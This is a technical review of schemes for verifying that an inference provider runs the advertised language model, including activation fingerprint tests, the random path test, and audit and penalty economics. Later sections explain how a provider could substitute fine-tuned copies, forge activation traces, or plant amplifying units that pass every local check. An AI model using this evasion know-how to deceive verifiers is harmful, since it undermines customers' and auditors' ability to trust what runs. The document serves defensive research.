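The test relies on the arbitrary numbering of hidden units. Unit 7 of one model has no more reason to resemble unit 7 of an unrelated model than any other unit. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 7 starts out as the original's unit 7 and usually keeps its role. The version of the test that uses activations works as follows:

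1. Run both models on the same token sequences and record the activations of every hidden unit in the MLP of each block.
2. Pair the units of the two models one to one, so that paired units have activations as similar as possible.
3. Calculate a rank correlation to see whether units tend to pair with units of the same or a nearby number.
4. Convert this into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values of all the blocks.

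If two unrelated models had five units each, the chance that their units would pair up in perfect numerical order would be 1 in 120. With thousands of units, the chance is practically zero.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All the related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's usual number format. Comparisons of Llama-2-7B with four unrelated models gave p-values from 0.25 to 0.88. Comparing outputs did not work nearly as well. CodeLlama is fine-tuned from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of the first Llama, which Meta trained separately.

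They also trained two 7B models of the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The p-value was between 0.12 and 0.48 at three earlier checkpoints and 0.14 after 18 billion tokens, so the test found no sign that units with the same number had become alike. The image-classifier experiments of Anchuri and colleagues didn't include a pair trained on identical data. But this result doesn't demonstrate that the two models' traces differ, because the test only failed to find a resemblance, and a p-value doesn't measure the distance between traces.

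A verifier can't use a tiny p-value to distinguish the advertised model from a fine-tuned copy, because both would produce one. A high p-value is more useful because it is evidence that the provider ran a model from a different training run, assuming the provider hasn't renumbered the model's units. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that works despite renumbering. It pairs the units twice, using two different sets of activations from the same block, and checks whether the pairings agree. The test still detected common descent after they retrained a single MLP of a fine-tuned model from scratch. This robustness helps developers detect disguised copies of their models, but it makes the test even less suitable for distinguishing a copy from the original.

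### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The differences between a model and its fine-tuned copies are the subject of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model and to its fine-tuned copy. They subtracted the activations in the middle layer unit by unit on the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over all the texts:

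average shift = mean( h_fine-tuned − h_original )

This average mostly cancels out differences that vary from text to text, leaving a constant shift. For example, suppose the difference at some unit averages 0.02 but typically varies by 0.5 between texts. A single text would not reveal the shift, but over 10,000 independent texts, the uncertainty of the mean falls to 0.005, a quarter of the shift.

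Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. For instance, some had learned false facts about baking or medicine, and others gave bad financial advice. To interpret the shift, the researchers inserted it into the model's activations and read off which tokens the model then predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included several forms of "culinary". They also added the shift while the model was writing, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

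The researchers gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

In this study, activations shifted even on web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. This is encouraging for trace separation, because a narrowly tuned substitute might also show shifted activations on queries that it answers normally. But the study compares distributions of activations over many texts. Identifying a model's purpose from 10,000 texts doesn't establish that the shift is larger than honest noise on one query.

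The effect is also much weaker for broader fine-tuning. The kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable shift. This is compatible with the separation between Llama-2 and its chat version, because activations can differ on every query without differing in a consistent direction. In the narrowly fine-tuned models, the shift became much less readable when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, and the agents largely failed when the amounts were equal. The added text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the intended false facts less well. A provider that fine-tunes on varied data could therefore weaken this particular signal without meaning to.

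### Do large models converge?

If all good models ended up with the same internal representations, trace separation might fail as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are converging in this way. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways. The paper suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and its title compares that shared model to Plato's ideal forms.

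Part of the reported trend turned out to be a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores by chance. First, larger models are wider, and when models have many units and researchers test them on few inputs, measures such as CKA are well above zero even for unrelated activations. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, while two 12-layer models have only 144.

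To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a picture in one model corresponded to the wrong caption in the other. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the score c that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score for an observed similarity s is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

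or zero if s is below c. If the observed similarity is 0.6 but shuffled data reach 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They then repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A third kind of measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance agreement on this measure is about 1% whatever the width, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

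Other critics have questioned the evidence for convergence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by counting shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour counts and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

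Wide layers probably also inflate REEF's scores by chance, since the scores come from 200 inputs and layers of up to several thousand units. When Zhang and colleagues added inputs, the similarity between unrelated models fell, as expected, and settled below 0.2. Related models stayed close to 1, so this effect does not explain the gap between the two groups.

Even complete convergence in the original sense would not refute trace separation. In the rotated-layer example, CKA is 1 and every distance between inputs is the same in both models, but the activations are still far apart unit by unit. Agreement on neighbours is a weaker condition, so it allows even more differences. Convergence would be a problem for a verifier that compared only the geometry of the activations, because unrelated models would resemble the advertised one. A verifier that knows the advertised weights can avoid this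 problem by comparing individual activation values.

### Units shared across training runs

Convergence would undermine that kind of comparison only if individual units matched. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such matches among models that differed only in their random seed. For each unit in one model, they searched a second model for the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens.

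With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation may be fairly high by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the second model's units within each layer, which keeps the layer's information but destroys the individual units. They counted a unit as universal if its best correlation with a real unit exceeded its best correlation with a mixed one by more than 0.5, on average across four other models. For example, a unit with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 would qualify.

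In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed. That is about 1.3%, the same share as in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers cite earlier work on image networks that may explain why so few units match when the geometry is similar. Networks can learn the same subspaces (the same set of directions overall) but divide them among their units differently.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training and found that the number of shared units grew slowly. The table gives the percentage of units that passed at different cut-offs.

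| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The counts depend heavily on which cut-off is chosen, but most units don't meet even the lowest of the three. The shared units seem unusually important, though. When Nandan and colleagues set them to zero, the models' predictions changed much more than when they set all the other units to zero.

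Shared units needn't have equal activations either. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit with the values 1, 2 and 3 correlates perfectly with one that has the values 10, 20 and 30. The search also counts a match anywhere in the second model, whereas the trace distance subtracts units with the same number. These studies therefore give no reason to expect close traces from separately trained models. They cover only small models, though, with at most a few hundred million weights. Larger models may share more units, but the numbering and scale of those units would still be arbitrary.

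### Why fine-tuned relatives are harder

Fine-tuned relatives don't have this protection. They inherit both the numbering and the scale of the original's units, so most of the differences between separate training runs never arise. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a unit has an average activation of zero and a typical size s in both models, and that its activations in the two models have a correlation of r. The typical difference between them is then

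s · √( 2(1 − r) )

For unrelated units, r is about 0 and the typical difference is 1.41s, which is larger than the activations themselves. The difference falls to 0.14s at a correlation of 0.99 and to 0.045s at 0.999. The last figure is within the 1 to 5% by which the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B varied between two versions of CUDA. A verifier would therefore easily notice an unrelated model on almost any setup, but might miss a model this closely related unless it knew the provider's exact software.

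Liu's study, which tested four real models as substitutes for Gemma-2-2B using an earlier version of the score, is consistent with this. Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version, came closest to passing, at 2.3 times the threshold, but failed on every attempt. This is some evidence that a verifier can distinguish an ordinary fine-tuned version of a model from honest runs. But Liu appears to have passed Gemma-2-2B-it's activations through a fitted linear map as well, even though the two models have the same units and don't need one. Errors in the map could account for part of the margin, so subtracting the two models' activations directly would have been a cleaner test.

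## Can a few random checks detect a different trace?

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to run the advertised model and compare its activations with the provider's, but few customers can afford to run it. Anchuri and colleagues designed the random path test for verifiers that can't run the model. The verifier uses the advertised weights to recompute a few of the provider's activations from the activations that feed into them. The chance of detecting a substituted model depends on how many activations would fail this check, and that number can be small even when the two models' traces are far apart.

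### The random path test

Suppose a provider advertises the toy network M but runs M′ on the input (2, 1). The test works as follows:

1. After M's training, its developer publishes a commitment to its eight weights.
2. The provider runs M′ and gets the trace (4, 3, 7, 1). It sends the output (7, 1) and a commitment to the trace.
3. The verifier replies with a random number, the challenge, which fixes a path from an output back to the input. Say the path starts at the second output.
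4. The provider opens that output (1), the activations of its parents (4 and 3) and M's weights on the two connections (1 and −1). The verifier checks the openings against the commitments and then makes a local check. It computes 4 − 3 = 1, which matches the claim.
5. The path continues to one of the two parents at random. At the second hidden unit, the verifier computes ReLU(4 − 1) = 3, which matches. At the first, it computes ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, but the provider claimed 4.
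6. The verifier accepts only if all the openings and all the local checks on the path are correct.

Both outputs pass because M and M′ have the same output weights. A path therefore exposes M′ only if it goes through the first hidden unit, which happens with probability 1/2.

The challenge has to come after the provider commits to its trace, so that the provider can't tailor the trace to the path. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for decentralised inference, likewise draws its sample positions only after the parties have posted their commitments.

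Many protocols save a round of messages by computing the challenge from the commitment with a hash function, but this would be risky here. The provider could change its trace slightly, see which path results, and repeat until the path misses the inconsistency. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured this attack on a related scheme, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. The provider needs two attempts on average if a path catches the substitute half the time, and usually only one if a path catches it 1% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without the extra round as an open problem.

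### Why not check isolated units?

A simpler test would pick one unit from anywhere in the network and make a single local check. Anchuri and colleagues rejected this because discrepancies in their experiments typically appeared only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the output was wrong. A path passes through every layer and ends at the input, which the provider can't alter because the verifier already knows it.

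Checking every layer helps when the failures are concentrated in a few layers. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal width, and every unit in one layer fails its local check. A path through all ten layers is certain to find a failure, while ten isolated checks at random positions find one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

However, following a path doesn't trace an error back to its source. If every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, choosing a random parent is the same as choosing a random unit from the whole layer, so the test amounts to one independent random check per layer. Each check relies on the claimed activations of all the unit's parents, but the test checks only one of them next.

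The observation about late layers is also about how much activations differ, which a local check doesn't test. In the toy pair, the only failed check is in the hidden layer, and the output layer passes. If fine-tuning has changed the weights in every layer, isolated checks in early layers could fail too.

### What the test costs

Anchuri and colleagues timed their method on Llama-2-7B and compared it with zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves every step of the computation cryptographically. They ran both on the same desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090, but took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper.

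| | Random path test | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

Committing to the trace took 5.8 ms, excluding the time to run the model. This was about 67,000 times as fast as producing the full proof, but the data sent to the verifier was about 19 times as large. Producing one Merkle opening added 0.007 ms.

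The proof is large because the Merkle tree is built on whole rows, so the provider has to send all 4,096 numbers in a row to open one activation. One row from each of the 192 tables, at four bytes per number, comes to 3.1 MB. Compression reduces this to 1.6 MB, the hashes add about 0.1 MB, and the researchers doubled the total to allow for the model's weights.

One row per table is enough to check a matrix multiplication because it treats each token separately. Attention combines numbers from several tokens, so checking it would also require rows from earlier tokens, which would probably make the proof larger than 3.4 MB.

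Full proofs have become much faster since zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a complete run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one newer GPU, or about 23 ms per token. This was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. If the 64 rows in each Llama-2 table correspond to 64 tokens, committing took about 0.09 ms per token, on a smaller model and an older GPU. The path test is therefore probably hundreds of times faster than the best current proofs, rather than tens of thousands.

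Sable's proofs have other drawbacks. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify. It also covers an integer version of the model, which agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86% of positions. Solberg describes another recent system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters, although by default each proof checks only one output token.

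Proving a run with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. A provider could hardly do that for every answer, but it could add a few milliseconds of hashing to each one.

### Distant traces can pass most checks

A trace can be far from the advertised model's without failing many local checks. Anchuri and colleagues don't analyse the distance and the number of failed checks separately, but their formulas show that the two can be almost unrelated. The toy pair on the input (2, 1) is an example. In the table, "recomputed" means that the verifier applies M's weights to the claimed activations of the unit's parents.

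| Unit | M's activation | Claimed (from M′) | Recomputed | Local check | Separation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 4 | 3 | fails | 0 |
| h₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 | passes | 0 |
| First output | 6 | 7 | 7 | passes | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 1 | passes | 1 |

Three of the four activations differ from M's, but only one local check fails. The local check compares the recomputed activation with the claimed one, while the separation value compares it with M's own. The separation value is therefore zero where the check fails and positive only where checks pass.

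The same holds in general. With primes for the substitute, as before, the difference between the two models' activations in layer i is the sum of two parts:

a′ᵢ − aᵢ = [ φ(a′ᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) − φ(aᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) ] + [ φ(a′ᵢ₋₁W′ᵢ) − φ(a′ᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) ]

The first bracket is the difference that earlier layers pass to layer i, and its absolute value is the separation value. The second bracket is the difference that the substitute's weights add in layer i. A local check tests only whether the second bracket is zero. A single changed weight in an early layer can therefore change every later activation while all the later checks pass.

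Conversely, a trace very close to M's can fail the check at every unit. Suppose M″ is a copy of M with each unit's first incoming weight raised by 0.001. On the input (2, 1), its trace is about (3.002, 3.002, 6.007, 0.003).

| Substitute | Trace distance from M | Failed local checks | Chance that one path catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M′ | 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| M″ | 0.0035 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

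M″ is more than 200 times closer to M than M′ is, but an exact check on any path detects it. A verifier that tolerated differences of 0.01 would accept M″ on every path and still detect M′ on half of them.

A path's average separation value can be well above zero even when the test on that path accepts a substitute model. In the toy pair, all four possible paths have an average of 0.5, and the test accepts the substitute on two of them. Anchuri and colleagues found that every average along their random paths was well above zero, but those averages alone don't establish their conclusion that the random path test distinguishes the models.

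If a trace passed every local check, it would equal M's, because both start from the same input and each layer would follow from the one before. So wherever a separation value is positive, at least one check must fail in an earlier layer. A positive value doesn't show how many checks fail, or how likely a random path is to find a failed check.

Counting how often the test accepts the substitute's trace would answer this directly. The paper describes running the test on that trace, say 50 times, for each query on which the traces are far enough apart. Its example target is an acceptance rate of at most 5%. Anchuri and colleagues write that their test never failed on models with very different behaviour, but they report no acceptance rates from this procedure. For the toy pair, the acceptance rate would be about 50%, although the pair has trace separation on every query.

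### Why a fine-tuned copy should fail many checks

M′ differs from M in one weight, but ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. For a unit with original weights wᵢ and fine-tuned weights w′ᵢ, the claimed and recomputed sums differ by

Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) a′ᵢ

before φ is applied. With thousands of changed weights, these terms are very unlikely to cancel exactly. The unit can still pass if φ hides the difference, as ReLU does when both sums are negative. But many steps in a transformer are plain matrix multiplications with no φ, so most units should fail an exact check.

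A check that allows for rounding should also distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version. Their weight matrices differ by about 6%. If these differences are unrelated to the activations, a typical sum also changes by about 6% of its usual size. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8% apart, so a tolerance of two steps allows a change of at most about 1.6%. If the changes in the sums are normally distributed, about four in five checks would fail, and the chance that ten independent checks all pass would be about one in ten million.

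Local checks have to tolerate less rounding error than a comparison of two complete runs. The verifier starts from the provider's claimed activations in the previous layer, so rounding differences from earlier layers don't accumulate, and it has to allow for the rounding in only one layer.

This suggests that the test would catch the chat-model substitution, but that is a prediction rather than a measured result. The prediction would be less reliable for an 8-bit copy, in which nearly every weight also changes, but by much less. Exact checks should still catch such a copy on most paths, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for hardware differences might let it through.

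### The 1/N limit

The test is weakest when only one unit fails its check. An earlier section described a network with an idle unit and a copy in which a certain phrase activates that unit. The other weights are the same, so every later activation follows correctly from the altered one, and only the idle unit fails. M′ is another example, in a layer of two units.

A path visits one unit in each layer, so the visit probabilities in a layer of N units add up to 1, and at least one unit is visited with probability 1/N or less. If the only failure is at that unit, one path detects it with probability at most 1/N. When the layer is fully connected to the next, each unit is visited with probability exactly 1/N.

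Anchuri and colleagues state this limit and expect it to matter mainly when a provider can forge its trace. But the idle-unit copy is a real model, and its trace comes from running it, so the limit can also apply when a provider substitutes another model without forging anything.

With k independent paths, the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

For N = 4,096, a 95% chance of detecting a single failing unit takes about 12,270 paths. If m units fail, each path's chance of detecting a failure rises from 1/N to m/N, and the number of paths needed falls quickly.

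| Failing units in a layer of 4,096 | Chance that one path finds one | Paths needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% | 12,270 |
| 41 | 1% | 298 |
| 410 | 10% | 29 |
| 2,048 | 50% | 5 |

Liu and Tsai checked random blocks of a quantised model file and found the same relationship, with the number of checks needed growing in proportion to N/m. When only one block is wrong, spot-checking takes nearly as much computation as recomputing the whole file. Similarly, 12,270 paths in the path test, at 3.4 MB each, come to about 42 GB, three times the size of a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. Sending each row only once would reduce this total, but the verifier would still receive most of the altered layer's weights.

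Full cryptographic proofs don't have this limit, in part because many of them encode the data so that one error affects a large share of the encoded values. A few random samples can then find it. Lim and Yong point out that a committed trace without such an encoding doesn't spread errors this way. Their scheme proves randomly chosen parts of the computation, so it can miss an error in a part that isn't chosen, however strong the proofs of the other parts are.

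Freivalds' algorithm, which *Maverick* (2026) uses to check matrix multiplications, also gets around the limit by checking a whole layer at once. The verifier multiplies each sum in the layer by a random number and adds up the results. In the toy pair, the correct sums in the hidden layer are (3, 3) and the claimed ones are (4, 3). With random multipliers r₁ and r₂, the two totals differ by r₁, so the check detects the error unless r₁ is zero. In exact arithmetic over a large set of numbers, a wrong product almost never passes, even if only one entry is wrong.

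The verifier needs access to all the weights and activations involved, which the path test is designed to avoid. For a single token, the check takes as much work as the multiplication. For 64 tokens in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it takes about one sixtieth as much work as the multiplication, because the verifier combines the weights once and reuses the result for every token.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two providers that give different answers, at least one of which is honest. Each provider commits to its trace and, for each activation, a hash of everything computed before it. A referee compares these commitments at the midpoint, continues in the first half if they differ and in the second half if they match, and repeats this until it finds the first activation on which the providers disagree. A single local check then shows which provider is right. For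 50 million activations, this takes about 26 rounds, however few units are wrong. The protocol requires a second provider that runs the same model with exactly the same rounding.

The path test could also improve if it favoured layers and units whose activations are more sensitive to tampering. Anchuri and colleagues are working on such a version, but have so far reported only that they have partial results.

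### Repeated audits and penalties

A low detection rate can be enough if the provider cheats often. Suppose it uses a substitute for a fraction α of its answers, and the test catches a substituted answer with probability p. After n independent audits of random answers, the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − αp)ⁿ

*IMMACULATE* gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of answers and the test catches 1% of those. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of detection. If p is 1/2, as in the toy pair, 59 audits are enough. At the 1/N limit for 4,096 units, it takes about 122,700. A large service may answer far more requests than that in a day, but a single customer might take years to send as many. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the size of the service, so several customers could share the work.

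The audits have to be independent. Lim and Yong note that if a provider proves several requests together with one random sample, they count as one audit. The provider must also have no way to behave honestly only when it is being checked. For this, *IMMACULATE* assumes that test requests look like ordinary ones. The path test may not need special requests, because committing adds little enough overhead to do for every answer. The verifier can then challenge a random share of a customer's real traffic, and the provider learns which answers the verifier chose only after committing to them.

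False alarms also add up over many audits. If an honest provider fails one path in 100,000 because of rounding, it has a 71% chance of failing at least once in 122,700 audits. A provider that cheats on 10% of answers at the 1/N limit would fail about one path in 41,000 because of the cheating, so even the failure rates would be hard to tell apart. Repeated auditing at very low detection rates therefore requires local checks that honest providers almost never fail.

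If a provider passes a series of audits, that shows only that it rarely cheats, or doesn't cheat in a way the test can detect. A customer who needs to rely on one medical or legal answer gains almost nothing from a test that would catch a wrong one only once in 4,096 times.

Penalties can make low detection rates useful in a different way. A provider that saves an amount s by substituting one answer, and pays a penalty F if caught, loses money on average when

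F > s / p

If the saving is a tenth of a cent and p is 1/4,096, any penalty above $4.10 is enough. The provider must also be unable to avoid paying it. Allen and colleagues describe systems in which the provider deposits collateral in advance, and a program on a blockchain can take it if the provider submits a wrong result. Lim and Yong observe that a provider may also refuse to respond to an unfavourable challenge. The rules therefore have to penalise refusals at least as heavily as failed checks, or a cheating provider would refuse.

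Anchuri and colleagues also suggest that customers could pay only for answers that pass the test. This is a much weaker deterrent, because the provider risks only the price of one answer. If a substitute saves 30% of that price, cheating is unprofitable only if p is above 30%. The test might catch an ordinary fine-tuned copy that often, but not a substitute with only a few altered units.

Basing penalties on typical savings also assumes that the provider only wants to save money. If the provider could gain $1 million by changing one answer, the penalty at the 1/N limit would have to exceed $4 billion.

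## Does the separation hold for traces constructed to deceive?

So far we have assumed that the provider submits the real trace of whatever model it ran, but it could instead make up the numbers before committing to them. Anchuri and colleagues tried four ways of forging a trace, and every forgery stayed some distance from the honest one. This is limited evidence that the random path test would catch forgeries, because the test doesn't measure that distance and they don't report how often it rejected the forged traces.

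### What the provider may choose

Anchuri and colleagues define three security notions, which all limit the probability that a provider gets away with a wrong answer. If the provider submits a trace t̃ containing the output out(t̃), the requirement is

Pr[ Δ(M(q), out(t̃)) > δ and the test accepts t̃ ] ≤ ε

The notions differ in how much the provider may invent. In other-model soundness, the provider runs a substitute model and submits that model's real trace. In strong other-model soundness, the output must still be the substitute's, but the provider can make up the rest of the trace. In full soundness, the provider can make up the output too.

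The toy network M shows how much this freedom matters. On the input (2, 1), M has the trace (3, 3, 6, 0). Suppose a substitute has output weights a tenth the size of M's and the trace (45, 35, 8, 1). The table shows the hardest trace to detect under each notion.

| Notion | Output | Rest of the trace | Hardest trace to detect | Chance that one path detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | Substitute's | Substitute's | (45, 35, 8, 1) | 100% |
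| Strong other-model soundness | Substitute's | Anything | (4, 3, 8, 1) | 75% |
| Full soundness | Anything | Anything | (4, 3, 7, 1) | 50% |

The substitute's real trace fails all four local checks. A forger who must output (8, 1) can reduce this to two failures, at the first hidden unit and the first output. A forger who can choose the output can reduce it to one.

Each row allows everything the row above allows, so full soundness implies strong other-model soundness, which implies other-model soundness. The reverse implications do not hold. In this example, a test that always detects the substitute's real trace misses a forged one a quarter of the time.

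The formal argument for the path test covers only other-model soundness, because trace separation compares the real traces of two models. Anchuri and colleagues write that the argument extends to full soundness for classifiers with two possible answers, since a cheat can only flip the answer. But having two possible answers restricts only the output, and the provider can still invent the trace. At most, this restriction means that strong other-model soundness would be enough for full soundness in these classifiers.

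### Four attempts at forgery

The experiments were meant to test security against a provider that knows the advertised weights and tries to work out activations that fit them.

Anchuri and colleagues first tried to forge traces from a classifier small enough to be an easy target. It sorts irises into three species from four measurements and has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They used gradient descent, the method normally used to adjust a network's weights in training, to search for activations that reproduce a known output. They made 50 attempts for each of 125 inputs. At a threshold of 0.001 for the average separation value in a layer, 78.6% of attempts passed in the output layer, but none passed in all three layers.

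They then ran a similar search on Llama-2-7B-chat, using prompts of up to ten tokens. For each attempt, they measured the separation along 5,000 random paths and one path chosen to have the lowest values. The lowest average on any path was 0.373, and the mean was 0.410.

Another approach is to work backwards from the output, undoing each layer by matrix inversion. On 120 inputs to the iris classifier, this always recovered the last layer, but no reconstruction came within 0.0001 of the honest activations in every layer, while 73.3% came within 0.1. ReLU obstructs the inversion because it doesn't preserve negative numbers. Anchuri and colleagues mention that inversion did work on layers that use the sigmoid, which is invertible, so this obstacle depends on the network's activation function.

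The fourth test comes closest to full soundness because it uses no substitute model. The researchers swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat's output, then searched for internal activations that would produce the swapped scores. The lowest separation was 0.031 and the mean was 0.041, about a tenth of the values in the other Llama test. They don't report how many searches succeeded.

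The number of trials is unclear. For the first Llama test, the paper gives both 22 and 25 as the number of prompts. At 30 attempts per prompt, that would be 3.3 or 3.75 million path measurements, but the stated total is about 3.5 million. For the swapped scores, the paper describes 10 attempts per prompt but uses 30 to calculate the total. The uncertainty matters little, because the paths and attempts for one prompt aren't independent. The methods had no success on the 22 to 25 prompts, but by the sample-size formula used earlier, they could still succeed on 11 to 13% of other prompts.

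### Distance from the honest trace

Anchuri and colleagues consider a forgery perfect if its average separation value is zero. The verifier can't apply this criterion because it has no access to the honest trace and can only make local checks.

The criterion can also overrate or underrate a forgery. In the toy network, the forged trace (3, 3, 7, 0) has a separation value of zero everywhere because its hidden activations are the same as M's. The criterion would therefore count it as a perfect forgery, yet the test rejects it on half of all paths. The trace (4, 3, 7, 1) would count as a failed forgery, even though the test accepts it on half of all paths.

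A provider that has the advertised weights can get the honest trace by running the model once, whereas the searches took up to 10,000 steps, so a provider trying to save money would have no reason to run them. The hard part of cheating is finding a trace that has a wrong output and fails few local checks, and none of the four methods was designed to minimise the number of failed checks.

The searches also seem to have been weak. The mean separation of 0.410 for Llama is about four times the median difference between the chat model and its base version, although the two figures come from different prompts. By the paper's measure, the provider would have done better to submit the base model's real trace.

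*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* reports that every substitute trained to imitate the advertised model failed. But an attack with full access to the scoring rule did worse than one without it, so the failures may be due more to how the attacks searched than to the difficulty of the task.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown resistance only to particular strategies on particular tasks, and that stronger attacks may exist. They suggest testing generative networks trained to produce consistent activations that look like honest ones. Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme for showing that a developer actually trained a model, gives reason for caution. Its designers argued from experiments that forging a proof would take as much work as producing an honest one, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*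 (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that a counterexample had refuted this and that the scheme was even less secure than the counterexample suggested.

### How the verdict depends on the tolerance

Even if one accepts distance as the measure, whether a forgery succeeds depends on the tolerance the verifier sets. The table shows the share of forgeries that fell within different tolerances. For the iris classifier, a forgery had to be within the tolerance in every layer. For Llama, the figures are shares of paths.

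| Test | Strict | Intermediate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irises, gradient descent | 0% at 0.001 | 2.5% at 0.0046 | 100% at 0.308 |
| Irises, matrix inversion | 0% at 0.001 | about 12% at 0.01 | 73.3% at 0.1 |
| Llama, gradient descent | 0% at 0.37 | 50% at 0.410 | 90% at 0.423 |
| Llama, swapped scores | 0% at 0.03 | 50% at 0.039 | 90% at 0.053 |

The high pass rates for irises aren't alarming in themselves, because the tolerance of 0.1 is a tenth of the inputs' range of 0 to 1. A verifier of such a small network doesn't need a tolerance that loose. Anchuri and colleagues consider 0.0001 reasonable.

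Comparisons on a large model must allow for more noise from honest runs. The 1 to 5% variation between CUDA versions mentioned earlier comes to 0.002 to 0.01 for an activation of 0.2. The lowest value for swapped scores, 0.031, is only about three times the upper end of that range.

These averages also don't show that some units match almost perfectly. In each hidden layer of the iris classifier, the closest unit was within 0.000001 of its honest value in every attempt, probably because ReLU had set it to zero in both traces. For the path test, the share of units that pass matters more than the average distance.

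A tolerance in the local checks creates a more basic problem. Only the honest trace can pass every exact check, but a tolerance lets a forger introduce a small error in one layer that later layers can enlarge. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that for any ReLU network and any positive tolerance, there is another network that computes exactly the same function but lets a forger reach any output within a set range. Every unit in every layer of the forged trace passes its check, so sampling more paths wouldn't help.

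Zamir's network contains extra units that are always zero in an honest run, so they have no effect on the answer. If a forger gives one of them a tiny value, the following layers amplify it. For example, a value of 0.001 that doubles 18 times grows to 262. An output weight of 0.15 turns this into a change of about 40, enough to move a score from −20 to 20, and none of these weights would look unusual.

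Zamir adds the vulnerable units deliberately, so the attack doesn't show that ordinary trained models can be steered in the same way. A reseller that serves Meta's published Llama weights can't add them. But a company that trains its own model could add them before it commits to the weights, and an auditor who tests only the model's answers would find nothing wrong. Even an honest commitment only fixes the weights, and doesn't show that they are free of such units. Anchuri and colleagues also warn that forgers might exploit rounding errors in quantised models. Exact arithmetic would rule out both attacks on the tolerance.

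### Do many paths have to agree?

Anchuri and colleagues give a general argument that forgery should be hard. To fool the test reliably, a trace must be consistent along many paths at once, and they say this constraint tightens combinatorially as networks get deeper and wider.

A forger can satisfy all but one of the local checks, so the 1/N limit applies however many paths there are. A fully connected network with 32 layers of 4,096 units has more than 10¹¹⁵ paths, but they share units, and there is only one check per unit, or about 131,000 in total. If the checks are exact, a wrong answer must fail on some paths, but not necessarily on many.

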